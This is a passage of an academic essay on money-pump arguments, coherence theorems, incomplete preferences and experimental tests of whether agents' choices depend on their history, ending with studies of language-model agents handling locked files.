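An agent that pays to go round in a circle loses something only if it wants the coins. The experimenter should check this separately, for example by offering a choice between A with ten coins and A with seven. An agent that pays for one lap and refuses another may be refusing only because it has fewer coins or less time left.

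One remedy is to make the fee very small. If each swap costs a hundredth of a coin, the agent has 9.97 coins after a lap, and the proof still applies because it works for any positive fee. A small fee also detects weaker preferences, but an agent may not bother to think about so little money. Glenn Harrison raised a similar complaint in 1994 about experiments on inconsistent betting choices. According to Braga's *Preference Reversal* (2003), Harrison calculated that an inconsistent decision cost people only about 0.6 cents on average, which gave them little reason to take care. Braga replies that this figure is probably a minimum, because nobody can observe what a bet is worth to the person choosing, and the true cost could be several times higher.

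The experimenter can also refund the fees and restore the lost steps after the lap, as in a path-reversal test. The refund has to be a surprise, since an agent that expects its money back isn't really paying. This makes the refund hard to use more than once with the same agent.

Starting an agent directly at (A, 7, 1) avoids the need for a refund. If this agent also refuses the next swap, the loss of coins and time is enough to explain the refusal.

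### A theorem without trades

A common objection to money pumps is that nobody offers people circular trades, and that anyone who was offered them would soon catch on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a related result that involves no trades, fees or adversaries.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a process that runs for a fixed number of steps. At each step the agent sees the whole state and takes an action, which fully determines the next state. The agent's policy may depend on the state and the time. Only the final state has value. They ask which policies could be the best for some assignment of values to final states.

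If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is best, so that case is trivial. The paper proves that some policies are best only in that case. One example is always staying put when every state can be reached from every other at each step. If staying in A is best, A must be at least as good as B and C, because the agent could have moved to either. The same reasoning applies to every other state, so all the states must be equally good.

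The general proof uses the backward calculation from the swap game. Write V(s, t) for the best final value that the agent can still reach from state s at time t. A best policy always moves to a state with the highest V it can reach. The argument then has three steps:

1. Suppose that two different states at time t can each lead to either X or Y, and that the policy goes to X from one and to Y from the other. The first choice requires V(X, t+1) ≥ V(Y, t+1) and the second requires the opposite, so the two must be equal.
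2. The final states that the policy reaches from X and from Y must then be equally valuable too, since a best policy achieves V.
3. These equalities can be chained together. If a chain connects all the final states, they all have the same value.

If the chains leave some final states unconnected, the policy is best under some assignment of values that are not all equal. Wentworth and Lorell group the states that must have equal values. No group can be both above and below another, because the two would then be a single group, so the groups can be ordered and numbered.

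The same reasoning applies to a swap game with no fees, in which the agent can move to any item at each step. If an agent always moves from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, then on the last step it chooses whichever item comes next over the other two. Each item is chosen this way from one of the three positions, so all three must be equally valuable to the agent. The experimenter only needs to know what the agent would do in each position, and doesn't have to take one agent round the circle.

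The theorem rules out a policy only if it makes sense just for an agent that is indifferent between all final states. For example, an agent might circle among A, B and C but always leave a fourth item, D. The theorem allows this policy, because it is best for an agent that likes A, B and C equally and dislikes D.

The theorem also doesn't remove the need to assume that agents want money. If each swap costs a coin and the state includes the agent's coins, an agent that pays to go round the circle moves from (A, 10) to (B, 9) to (C, 8) to (A, 7). No state occurs twice, so its choices never contradict each other, and they are the best choices for an agent that prefers to have fewer coins.

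Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the other limits. They call the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. It is easy to let chance affect the next state, but the proof no longer works if the agent is unsure which state it is in. The theorem also depends on there being no rewards along the way, because any policy can be made the best one if such rewards can be chosen freely. Finally, it assumes that the agent has no memory apart from the state.

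That last condition matters most for whether the past affects choices, because it assumes that every agent in the theorem is state-based. The theorem can show that a state-based policy doesn't fit any interesting values over final states, but it can't show that an agent cares about its past.

One commenter objects that the theorem assumes what it should prove, because coherence arguments usually start from preferences and derive a utility function, whereas this one starts with values over outcomes. I think the objection is half right. Wentworth and Lorell start from the agent's policy and ask whether any values over outcomes would fit it, so they don't assume that the agent has such values. But they do assume that values attach only to final states, and the theorem depends mostly on that assumption.

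### Measuring the money lost

The amount a trader could extract from someone also measures how inconsistent that person is. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) define the *money pump index* as the money one can extract from a consumer whose purchases violate the axioms of revealed preference, which are the conditions that purchases satisfy if the shopper is maximising a stable utility function. Under one of these axioms, GARP, if a shopper's purchases reveal, directly or through a chain of choices, that she prefers one basket to another, the preferred basket must not have been cheaper on the day she bought the other (Andrews 2026, *Revealed Rationality*).

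Suppose apples cost £2 and loaves £1 on Monday, and a shopper buys four apples and one loaf for £9. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys one apple and four loaves, again for £9. Each basket would have cost only £6 on the other day, so she has preferred each basket to the other when the other was cheaper. If the prices keep alternating, a trader could buy each basket on the day it costs £6 and sell it to her on the day she pays £9. The trader would make £6 for every £18 she spends, so the index, which expresses the loss as a share of spending, is one third.

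For a cycle of purchases x₁ to xₙ at prices p₁ to pₙ, with xₙ₊₁ standing for x₁ again, the formula is

index = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₙ·xₙ]

Echenique and colleagues applied the money pump index to records of households' food spending. They found many violations, but the index values were mostly small, and after allowing for error in the data they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational.

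Nobody ran a money pump on these households, so they paid no fee to change their state. But the data don't record what they already had at home. A shopper who stocked up on apples on Monday has a good reason to buy bread on Tuesday, and the index would count this as inconsistency.

The index also has practical drawbacks. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment on the original paper by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, shows that the index's mean and median over all of a shopper's cycles are too hard to compute for large datasets. Andrews notes that money pump indices can jump when a choice changes only slightly, although, unlike some rival measures, they are positive exactly when GARP fails.

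### Pumping people in the laboratory

A few experimenters have taken money from people in this way, using *preference reversals*, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported in 1971. People choose between a safe bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a long shot, with a low chance of a large one. They also state a price for each. Many choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In one of the original experiments, with real payoffs, this happened in 32% of cases and the opposite inconsistency in 5%.

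In an interview after an experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded how one student reacted to being money-pumped. His safe bet had a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1 in 36 chance of losing 100. The long shot had an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25 in 36 chance of losing 150. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, about 386 and 385 points. He had chosen the safe bet all three times, but he priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550.

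Lichtenstein sold the student the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and bought that back for 401, leaving her 149 points ahead. Halfway through, he remarked that he was losing money, but he still agreed to the last trade. Afterwards he conceded that his answers were inconsistent, but he didn't want to price the long shot below 400 and still said he would be happier playing the safe bet.

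The recruit made three choices between contracts, whereas the student made one choice between bets and stated two prices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that reversals come mainly from people answering differently when they set a price and when they choose, especially from overpricing long shots, rather than from cyclical preferences. Braga notes that many people in that study priced a long shot at some amount and then chose a smaller sum over the bet. Someone like that can lose money on a circle that mixes prices and choices, but might refuse one made up only of swaps.

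Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, tested whether being pumped changes people's answers. Participants worked through six pairs of bets, choosing one from each pair and pricing both, and then did it all again. In one group, the experimenter pumped each person once for every pair on which they had reversed, between the two runs. Someone who chose the safe bet but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5 would lose $2 from a stake of $7. Participants knew that the experimenter could make any trade consistent with their answers, but not that this would happen. Braga gives the results:

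| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Reversals fell by 0.82 per person in the pumped group and by only 0.21 in the other, and Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent once somebody has exploited them. But the pumped group started with more reversals, before anyone had lost money, and the two groups finished almost level. The price gap, which is the difference between the two prices when someone reversed, fell by about the same amount in both groups, $1.50 and $1.38. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from practice, or from an unusually inconsistent first run.

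Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, found a much clearer effect with a harsher design. They money-pumped people immediately after each reversal and repeated the same pair of bets until the answers were consistent. Of 83 participants, 29 reversed on the first pair and took an average of 1.7 rounds to become consistent. Five of these 29 reversed on the second pair and none on the third. Of the 54 who answered the first pair consistently, 11 reversed on the second.

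By the third pair, Chu and Chu had pumped 40 people at least once, and one of them reversed, compared with six of the 43 they had never pumped. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, but those who had lost money had already shown a tendency to reverse, so the bias should run against the result. They do seem to have learned from their losses.

It is less clear what people learned. Braga points out that the participants never got to play the bets, so their preferences between them didn't matter. They only had to make their prices agree with their choices, which they could do without working out what they wanted. Some evidence suggests that the lesson carries over to other tasks. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes a 2003 experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren in which people who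 had been through a money pump were also more consistent about hypothetical gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. They mainly lowered their prices for long shots. In a later experiment, Cherry and Shogren got similar effects just by explaining money pumps with made-up examples.

Loomes and colleagues doubt that this tells us much about everyday life, where people rarely lose money within minutes of an inconsistent answer unless a con artist targets them. In their experiment, people traded repeatedly in markets where nobody exploited their inconsistent choices to take their money. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals persisted.

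## Can an agent that acts on its history avoid being drained?

An agent with fixed values refuses to complete a costly cycle, but so do many agents without them. Even an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can keep its money if it looks ahead or sticks to a plan. Sticking to a plan means acting on the past. As with the collector, then, a refusal doesn't show that the agent is state-based.

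### Three ways to face the same offers

Suppose an agent with these circular preferences holds A. A trader offers to swap its A for C, then C for B, then B for A-minus (A with a little less money). The agent prefers A-minus to B, and it prefers C to A-minus. If it refuses any trade, the series ends, and it knows all this in advance.

A *myopic* agent treats each offer as the last it will ever get. Like the dean's recruit, it accepts all three.

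A *foresighted* agent uses *backward induction*, predicting its last choice first and working back from there. At the third offer, it would swap B for A-minus. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A-minus, so it would refuse and keep C, which it prefers. This means accepting the first offer leads to C, which it prefers to A, so it swaps once and pays nothing.

A *resolute* agent makes a plan at the start and keeps to it. Circular preferences make it hard to choose a plan, because for every outcome there is another that the agent prefers. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses a rule that still excludes A-minus, since A is better than both A-minus and everything that A-minus is better than. The agent may aim for A, B or C. Suppose it aims for B.

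| Agent | C for A | B for C | A-minus for B | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | A-minus |
| Foresighted | Accepts | Refuses | Would accept | C |
| Resolute, aiming for B | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | B |

Planning helps only if the agent keeps to the plan. A *naive* agent might also aim for B but make a new plan at every step. By the third offer it can no longer get A, so it compares B with A-minus and pays.

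Suppose another agent with the same preferences and the same money starts with B and is offered A-minus. It accepts because it has no earlier plan to keep, although the resolute agent refused in the same state. The resolute agent's choices depend on its history and the foresighted agent's don't, but neither agent trades all the way around the cycle.

Being resolute also makes planning harder. If the best choice at one point can depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent has left behind, the agent can't find the best plan by working backwards one step at a time. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (2013) interprets resolute choice, an idea from the philosopher Edward McClennen, as cooperation between the successive selves of one decision maker. Jaffray proposes versions of it that prevent money pumps and are still practical to compute.

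### Making a foresighted agent pay

In a version Rabinowicz devised, the trader can get a foresighted agent to complete the cycle by repeating any offer it refuses, up to three offers in total. The agent knows that it would accept whatever came last. If it accepts C and then B, it will end with A-minus, and if it accepts C but refuses B, it will be offered B again and end with that. It prefers A-minus to B. If it refuses C at the start, the best it can reach is B. So it accepts C, then B, then A-minus.

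This reasoning requires the agent to trust itself to choose well even after it has made a mistake. An agent that expects one mistake to lead to another may predict a different ending and refuse the first swap. Gustafsson therefore prefers the *Upfront Money Pump*, in which the agent holds A and the trader leaves as soon as it accepts one of three offers:

1. A-minus for A
2. B for A
3. C for A

At the third offer the agent would take C. If it refused the second offer, it would therefore end with C, and it prefers B to C, so it would take B. If it refused the first offer, it would then end with B, and it prefers A-minus to B. So it accepts A-minus at the first offer, although it could have kept A by refusing all three.

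Here the agent needs to trust itself only while it has made no mistakes. If it reached the third offer without a mistake, it would take C there. But then refusing the second offer would have meant choosing C over B, which is a mistake, so it can't reach the third offer without one. By the same reasoning, it can't reach the second offer without a mistake either. If small changes in money don't affect the agent's preferences, a longer version of the pump can make it pay more than $1,000,000.

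The agent that pays in this test pays once to keep A, because it knows that it would otherwise swap A away, and it never goes through the cycle of trades. A resolute agent refuses all three offers and keeps A, so the trader can take money from the agent that ignores its past but not from the one that acts on it.

### Does a plan give the agent a reason to refuse?

In the Upfront Money Pump, the foresighted agent would take C at the third offer regardless of what it had planned. This follows from Gustafsson's version of separability, which concerns whether a choice is rational. One can object that this assumes the agent's memory makes no difference. Someone who remembers having had A for free, and knows what the trader is doing, could refuse.

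The reply is that under separability an agent can remember everything, but its memory of a closed option is not a reason to choose one way or another. Gustafsson defends this by examining six ways an agent might be resolute.

| Approach | How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan even when it prefers not to | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational |
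| Revision | It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it has to give up its old preferences, they were at fault |
| Constraint | It becomes unable to depart from the plan | Someone who makes a plan can still break it |
| Second-order | It has a separate preference for steadfastness | Its overall preferences should already include this |
| Fine-grained | It cares how it reached an outcome, as well as what the outcome is | The reasons for the plan no longer apply |
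| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers to depart | Departing isn't irrational if the agent has no preference for staying |

Gustafsson adds that the original problem doesn't give the agent an initial option to revise its preferences or bind its future choices. A trader who did allow this could charge so much for it that the agent would prefer not to do it.

A defender of the counter-preferential approach can point out that following the plan leaves the agent better off than never having made it. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent ends with A instead of A-minus. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that by the third offer the agent is choosing between A and C, and it prefers C.

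The most important disagreement is over the fine-grained approach, which revives the defence that an agent may rank A-minus below B when it could have kept A for free. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about that lost chance for its own sake, because it is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this restricts what an agent may rationally want, which a purely formal decision theory doesn't do. The pump therefore shows how circular preferences harm an agent that ignores closed options. That an agent ought to ignore them is a separate judgement, which someone who values keeping to a plan can reject.

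An experimenter can leave that question open, because irrational agents can refuse trades too. Under any of the first five approaches, an agent that planned to keep A would refuse C at the third offer, while an agent placed there without a plan would accept it. A route test would therefore detect all five approaches but couldn't tell them apart. The conservative agent prefers C to A, so it abandons its plan and the trader can still pump it.

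### Options an agent can't compare

The conservative approach does better when an agent's preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who can't compare an apple with an orange. If they were indifferent, making the apple slightly worse would make them prefer the orange. If they have a *preferential gap* instead, they may still prefer neither.

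No utility function fits an agent that prefers A to A-minus but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell explain why with the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either. If having no preference meant assigning equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, so pepperoni could not be better than mushroom.

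Suppose the agent starts with A, ten coins and two steps left. The trader offers B for free and then offers A back for one coin. The agent may accept both offers, since neither asks it to give up something for an option it likes less. It would then have A and nine coins, when it could have kept A and all ten. But it isn't forced to accept both, and if it decided on each offer by tossing a fair coin, it would do so a quarter of the time. Gustafsson calls this a *non-forcing* pump and notes that it is a poor way to make money, because the trader may end up having only swapped B for A.

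The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that the agent protect itself by never taking something worse than an option it has already turned down. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen develops a formal version called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step the agent considers the plans its present preferences allow and avoids any that was worse than a plan it could have followed earlier.

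Under Petersen's rule, an agent that has swapped A for B and has ten coins and one step left won't pay a coin to get A back, because A with nine coins is worse than A with ten, which it turned down. A second agent with the same preferences that starts in this same state, (B, 10, 1), may accept the offer, because it has never turned down A with ten coins.

The table compares this rule with two simpler ones for deciding between options the agent can't compare.

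| Rule | Starts with A, offered B | Has swapped A for B, offered A for a coin | Starts with B, offered A for a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep what you have | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Toss a coin | Accepts half the time | Accepts half the time | Accepts half the time |
| Petersen's rule | May accept | Refuses | May accept |

The agent following Petersen's rule passes the costly-cycle test but fails the route test, while the agent that always keeps what it has passes both. But the route test exposes the first agent only if the comparison agent, which started with B, sometimes accepts. If the comparison agent refuses every time, the test can't distinguish the two. Training agents to choose at random across a gap would make the difference easier to see.

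An agent that follows Petersen's rule ranks final states the same way whatever route it took, and it wouldn't pay to reach B by one route instead of another. It uses its history only to decide which of several acceptable options to avoid. If its state included a list of the options it had refused, the agent would be state-based.

The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that these are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming. Suppose it gave up Z and now has to choose between X and Y. The rule could make it act against its preferences only if X were worse than Z, so that it had to take Y, and Y were worse than X. By transitivity, Y would then also be worse than Z. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both options were worse than Z and kept Z.

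### Turning caution into a pump

Gustafsson recommends a different defence, which is to refuse the first swap. If the agent gives up A and ends up with A-minus, he argues, it should regret giving up A. Its second choice merely turned down B, which it doesn't prefer to A-minus. He then constructs a pump that exploits this caution. The agent starts with A and ten coins, and the trader leaves as soon as it accepts one of four offers:

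1. Keep A and pay one coin
2. Keep A and pay two coins
3. Swap A for B
4. Swap A for B and pay one coin

Suppose the agent can't compare A with B even after these small payments. At the fourth offer, it might either keep A or pay a coin for B. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting B at a higher price and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so a cautious agent would accept. At the second offer, the choice is between A with eight coins and B with ten, and the agent might choose either. If it refuses the first offer, it could therefore end up with A and eight coins, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to A and nine coins, so it pays one coin immediately.

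A myopic agent would refuse the first offer, because A with nine coins is worse than A with ten. The cautious agent looks ahead and loses money because it can't rely on its later choices. Under Petersen's rule, an agent that has refused to pay one coin for A won't later pay two, and an agent that has refused B for free won't later pay for it. It can therefore safely turn down the first offer and end with either A or B without paying anything.

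In a reply to Thornley, Gustafsson objects that an agent holding B has no reason at that point to rule out A-minus, because it shouldn't matter that the agent could have kept A earlier. He identifies the rule as the conservative approach and argues that his defence of separability excludes it.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Gustafsson accepts that the agent may refuse A-minus, and the conservative approach conflicts with separability only if rationality requires refusing. The two sides still disagree about whether an agent that knows it will refuse A-minus may swap A for B. Gustafsson says it may not, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will actually do later. But he allows it to depend on what the agent believes it will do. An agent that is certain it will refuse A-minus seems to take no risk by accepting B, so this looks like the weakest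 step in his argument.

### Does an agent that refuses every pump have a utility function?

Writers on AI safety often cite *coherence theorems*, which are supposed to show that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility is liable to end up with something worse, by its own standards, than it could have had. Thornley argues that no such theorems exist. The best-known candidate, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, identifies the conditions, including completeness, under which an expected-utility function can represent an agent's preferences. It has no implications about losses. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments connect preferences to losses, but they rely on disputable assumptions such as separability.

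If Thornley is right, an agent can refuse every costly cycle without a utility function. An agent that follows Petersen's rule is an example. Wentworth and Lorell's toy coherence theorem doesn't contradict this, because it assumes an agent with no memory apart from the state, and Petersen's rule needs a record of what the agent has turned down.

Wentworth and Lorell also argue, in *Why Not Subagents?*, that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. Suppose the pizza eater has mushroom and swaps only for something they prefer. They refuse anchovy and miss a later chance to swap it for pepperoni. They could do better by committing in advance to accept anchovy some of the time, and enough such commitments would make them behave as if their preferences were complete.

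This is a good argument against always keeping what you have. But an agent that follows Petersen's rule and expects the pepperoni offer will accept anchovy anyway, so it gains nothing from the commitment. If it is unsure whether the offer will come, it can treat anchovy as a gamble on getting pepperoni. The harder case is an agent that hasn't thought of the later offer, which may be common outside small decision trees.

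Another worry is that Petersen's rule might gradually complete an agent's preferences. Every option the agent turns down adds to what it will no longer accept, so after many trades it might behave like an agent with a utility function. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't choose between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still picked the direction arbitrarily.

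Petersen also examines cases in which the agent faces options it hadn't foreseen. The agent's preferences become more complete only if such options appear, and even then the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much more complete they can become, however many choices the agent makes. Still, an experimenter who tests an agent late in a long series of trades could mistake the effect of its earlier refusals for a fixed preference. A copy of the agent that hasn't refused anything would be free to choose either way.

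## How can memory and belief be told apart from caring about the past?

A route test can show that an agent's choices depend on how it reached its present state, but not why. An agent that follows Petersen's rule fails the test because it keeps a record of what it has turned down. Other agents fail because one route taught them something or left them hungry.

### Two doors and a sign

An agent may open only one of two doors, and a prize worth ten coins is equally likely to be behind either. The agent can reach the doors through a plain corridor or through one with a sign that points to the correct door 80% of the time. It cares only about how many coins it ends up with, so it has a final-state utility.

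After the plain corridor, each door is worth five coins on average, so the agent may as well choose at random. After a sign pointing left, the left door is worth eight coins and the right door two, so the agent opens the left one. The doors, the coins and the time left are the same in both cases, but the agent's choice depends on its route.

An experimenter who only counted how many agents opened the left door would miss the sign's effect, because the sign points left half the time and so about half the agents open the left door on either route. The effect appears if the experimenter also offers six coins for walking away. Agents from the plain corridor accept, because they expect only five coins from opening a door, while agents who saw the sign expect eight and open one. This difference could easily be mistaken for greater boldness in the agents who saw the sign.

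The two groups therefore have different belief states. For a state s and a history h, a belief state can be written as

b(s) = P(s | h)

For an agent that saw the sign point left, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize on the left | sign points left) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

An agent that can't see the whole state can do as well by acting on its belief state as by acting on its full history. *Agent-BRACE* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, credits this result to Karl Johan Åström (1965). *PABU* (2026) calls an ideal belief state a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps everything needed for the decision.

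This result assumes that the agent's rewards depend on states and actions. The collector in the swap game doesn't fit that assumption, because it would need its history even if it could see the whole present state. The agent in the corridor needs its history only because it can't see behind the doors.

### Making beliefs the same

The simplest remedy is to announce the state, for example by telling every agent where the prize is. The sign then gives them no further information. This works only if the agents believe the announcement and use it. They will then all open the same door, so the experimenter has to look for an effect of the route in some other choice.

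The experimenter can also make the routes uninformative, for example by tossing a coin after the agent arrives to decide where to hide the prize. The agent has to know about the coin toss, or it may follow the sign anyway.

A third remedy is to match the evidence. Both corridors could have the same sign. More usefully, one corridor could have two independent signs that contradict each other. They cancel out, since

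(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

An agent that passed both signs should therefore have the same belief state as one from the plain corridor, although their histories differ. If the two agents still choose differently, the information on the signs can't justify the difference. But an agent that trusts the latest sign more than the earlier one won't end up with a belief of 0.5.

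The experimenter can check for this by separately asking agents how likely the prize is to be on the left and paying them for accuracy. Such a question would have helped in the card experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, where people may have had different suspicions about the two bags. Asking a separate group is safest, because the question may prompt people to think about the odds when they otherwise wouldn't.

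### Inferring goals and beliefs together

Sometimes the experimenter can't control what an agent believes and has to infer it from the agent's choices. Programmers face this problem when they train an AI system on people's choices between *partial trajectories*, such as short clips of a robot moving.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. In clip A, the robot loses one point and ends at the left edge of a grid. In clip B, it loses two points but, on an ordinary grid, ends closer to the treasure. Someone who believes the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A. If a program assumes that this person knows the real layout, it will conclude that they value the left edge for its own sake.

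Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip h that ends in state s as

score(h) = sum of the rewards along h + V(s)

where V(s) is what the person expects to follow from s, rightly or wrongly. The larger the difference between two scores, the more likely the person is to choose the higher one. By fitting the rewards and V together, a program can attribute some choices to mistaken beliefs.

One test used two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that walls were solid and the other believed the robot could pass through them, so they made different choices. The program recovered the same goal from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

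Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V then cancels:

score(h) − score(h′) = rewards along h − rewards along h′

In the forward-looking route test, the walker who pays a coin to avoid the lawn would reach the same door by crossing it, so beliefs about what happens after the door can't explain the payment.

The cancellation fails if the route changes what the agent expects from the final state. In the door example, arriving past the sign is worth eight coins and arriving by the plain corridor is worth five. The agent would pay almost three coins to walk past the sign because it would learn something, not because it likes that corridor. Marklund and Van Roy also assume that the person's goals can be written as rewards that add up over steps. Their method can tell a mistaken belief from a reward for moves, but it cannot represent the collector.

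### Four ways to change the record

An agent's beliefs about the present usually come from a record of the past, kept in its head, a notebook or a file. An experimenter who can change this record can find out how the agent's route to its present state affects its choice.

| Change | What it isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the record | Whether the effect depends on the record or on some other trace of the route | Whether the record mattered as information or for its own sake |
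| Shorten it | Which part of the record the effect depends on | Why that part matters |
| Replace it with another agent's | Whether the record alone is enough to produce the effect | Whether the agent takes the record to be its own |
| Alter one fact in it | Whether that fact makes the difference | Whether the fact is useful or just matters to the agent |

Erasing the record doesn't distinguish the collector from the agent that found out C was broken, because neither can act on its route once the record is gone. Replacing the record with one written by someone else can distinguish them if the agent knows that someone else wrote it. An agent that reads that C is broken will avoid C, but a collector that reads that someone else held B still hasn't held B.

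The most precise method is to tell the agents the present state and alter their record of how they got there. Suppose the experimenter truthfully tells both agents which items work, then changes "came through C" to "came through B" in their records. The agent that cares only about its final item has no reason to change its choice, while the collector will now try to get C. An agent that responds to a fact with no bearing on what it can still get either cares about the past or mistakenly thinks the fact is useful.

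Psychologists can't erase a person's memory on demand, so they compare choices people remember with choices they have forgotten. In the *free-choice paradigm*, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, argue that this change depends on remembering the choice. But in *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, ratings had shifted a week later even for choices people had forgotten. This suggests that the choice left some trace outside conscious memory.

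Comparisons between remembered and forgotten choices are hard to interpret because people don't forget choices at random. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* gives two possible explanations for the link between memory and changed ratings. People who remember a choice may adjust their ratings to agree with it, or a large change in liking may make the choice easier to remember or guess.

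The free-choice paradigm also has a flaw. Ratings are noisy, and a choice gives extra information about what the person already liked, so the second rating may agree with the choice even if the choice changed nothing. According to the review *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, ratings can shift toward the choice even when people give both ratings before they choose. Earlier studies found this shift in amnesic patients, but the artefact alone could have produced it.

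### When the record is a text

Changing the record is much easier with a language model, because its record is its *context*, the text it receives when it chooses. According to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), the text so far determines the internal state of a standard model with fixed parameters. Chance enters only when the program picks the next word from the model's probabilities. Two runs with identical contexts therefore have the same internal state, whatever happened in the world beforehand.

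The experimenter decides whether a language-model agent can be history-dependent. *PABU* notes that such agents usually receive their full history as a growing prompt. If the experimenter instead supplies only the present state, any difference a test finds between routes is due to chance.

Shortening the record is also easy, but it can change two things. In *ABBEL* (2025), a model writes a summary of what it knows after each step, then acts on that summary instead of its full history. Its choices might change because it has lost the history or because writing the summary made it think. The researchers therefore also ran a version in which the model writes the summaries but keeps the full history. A route test needs the same control, and the experimenter should check that the summaries don't mention the route.

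### Locked files and swapped reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested how language models use their record when the state keeps changing. An agent has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. The opening message lists the locked files. Occasionally, a background job flips the lock on one file and names the file, but doesn't report whether it is now locked. The agent can always work out the present state, but only from its history.

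The researchers tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a log file when it acted without writing any reasoning first, and in about 2% when it reasoned before each command. The rates for Qwen3.5-9B were 15.2% and about 4%. In episodes of eight turns, deleting the earlier reasoning from the context made little difference to how often either model broke the rule, as long as the model reasoned afresh each time. In episodes of sixteen turns, Qwen3-8B broke the rule less often when it kept its old reasoning (1.7% against 4.6%).

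Old notes could also lead to mistakes. In 75 cases, a model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the background job then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file anyway in 31 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed its notes. From its choices alone, an observer couldn't tell whether the model was sticking to a plan or relying on an outdated note.

Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, and had each model write its reasoning for both versions. Neither model ever moved the locked file when it acted on the reasoning it had written for the locked version. They next gave the model with the locked file the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version.

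| Times the model moved the file | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| File unlocked, own reasoning | 45 | 41 |
| File locked, own reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| File locked, reasoning written for the unlocked version | 43 | 41 |

In at most two pairs, changing the history while holding the reasoning fixed affected whether the model moved the file. An experimenter who alters a fact in the history but leaves the old reasoning in place may therefore see no effect and wrongly conclude that the agent ignores its past. The experimenter has to alter the history before the agent reasons. The result isn't universal. In a further test where the file's lock had been flipped once, swapping the reasoning redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

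The experiment also shows the limits of two remedies for differences in belief. To test announcing the state, the researchers placed an accurate table of all the locks just before the command, with no reasoning. On these saved histories, the table reduced Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 49% to 32%, while the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%. The model often moved files that the table listed as locked.

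Asking the model what it believed was unreliable too. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered almost perfectly about files whose locks had not changed, but after an odd number of flips it tended to give the old value. Its answers and its actions also depended on different parts of the prompt, so the belief it reports may not be the one it acts on.

### Choices that don't follow from beliefs

Experiments on language models show why two agents with the same beliefs can choose differently without wanting different things.

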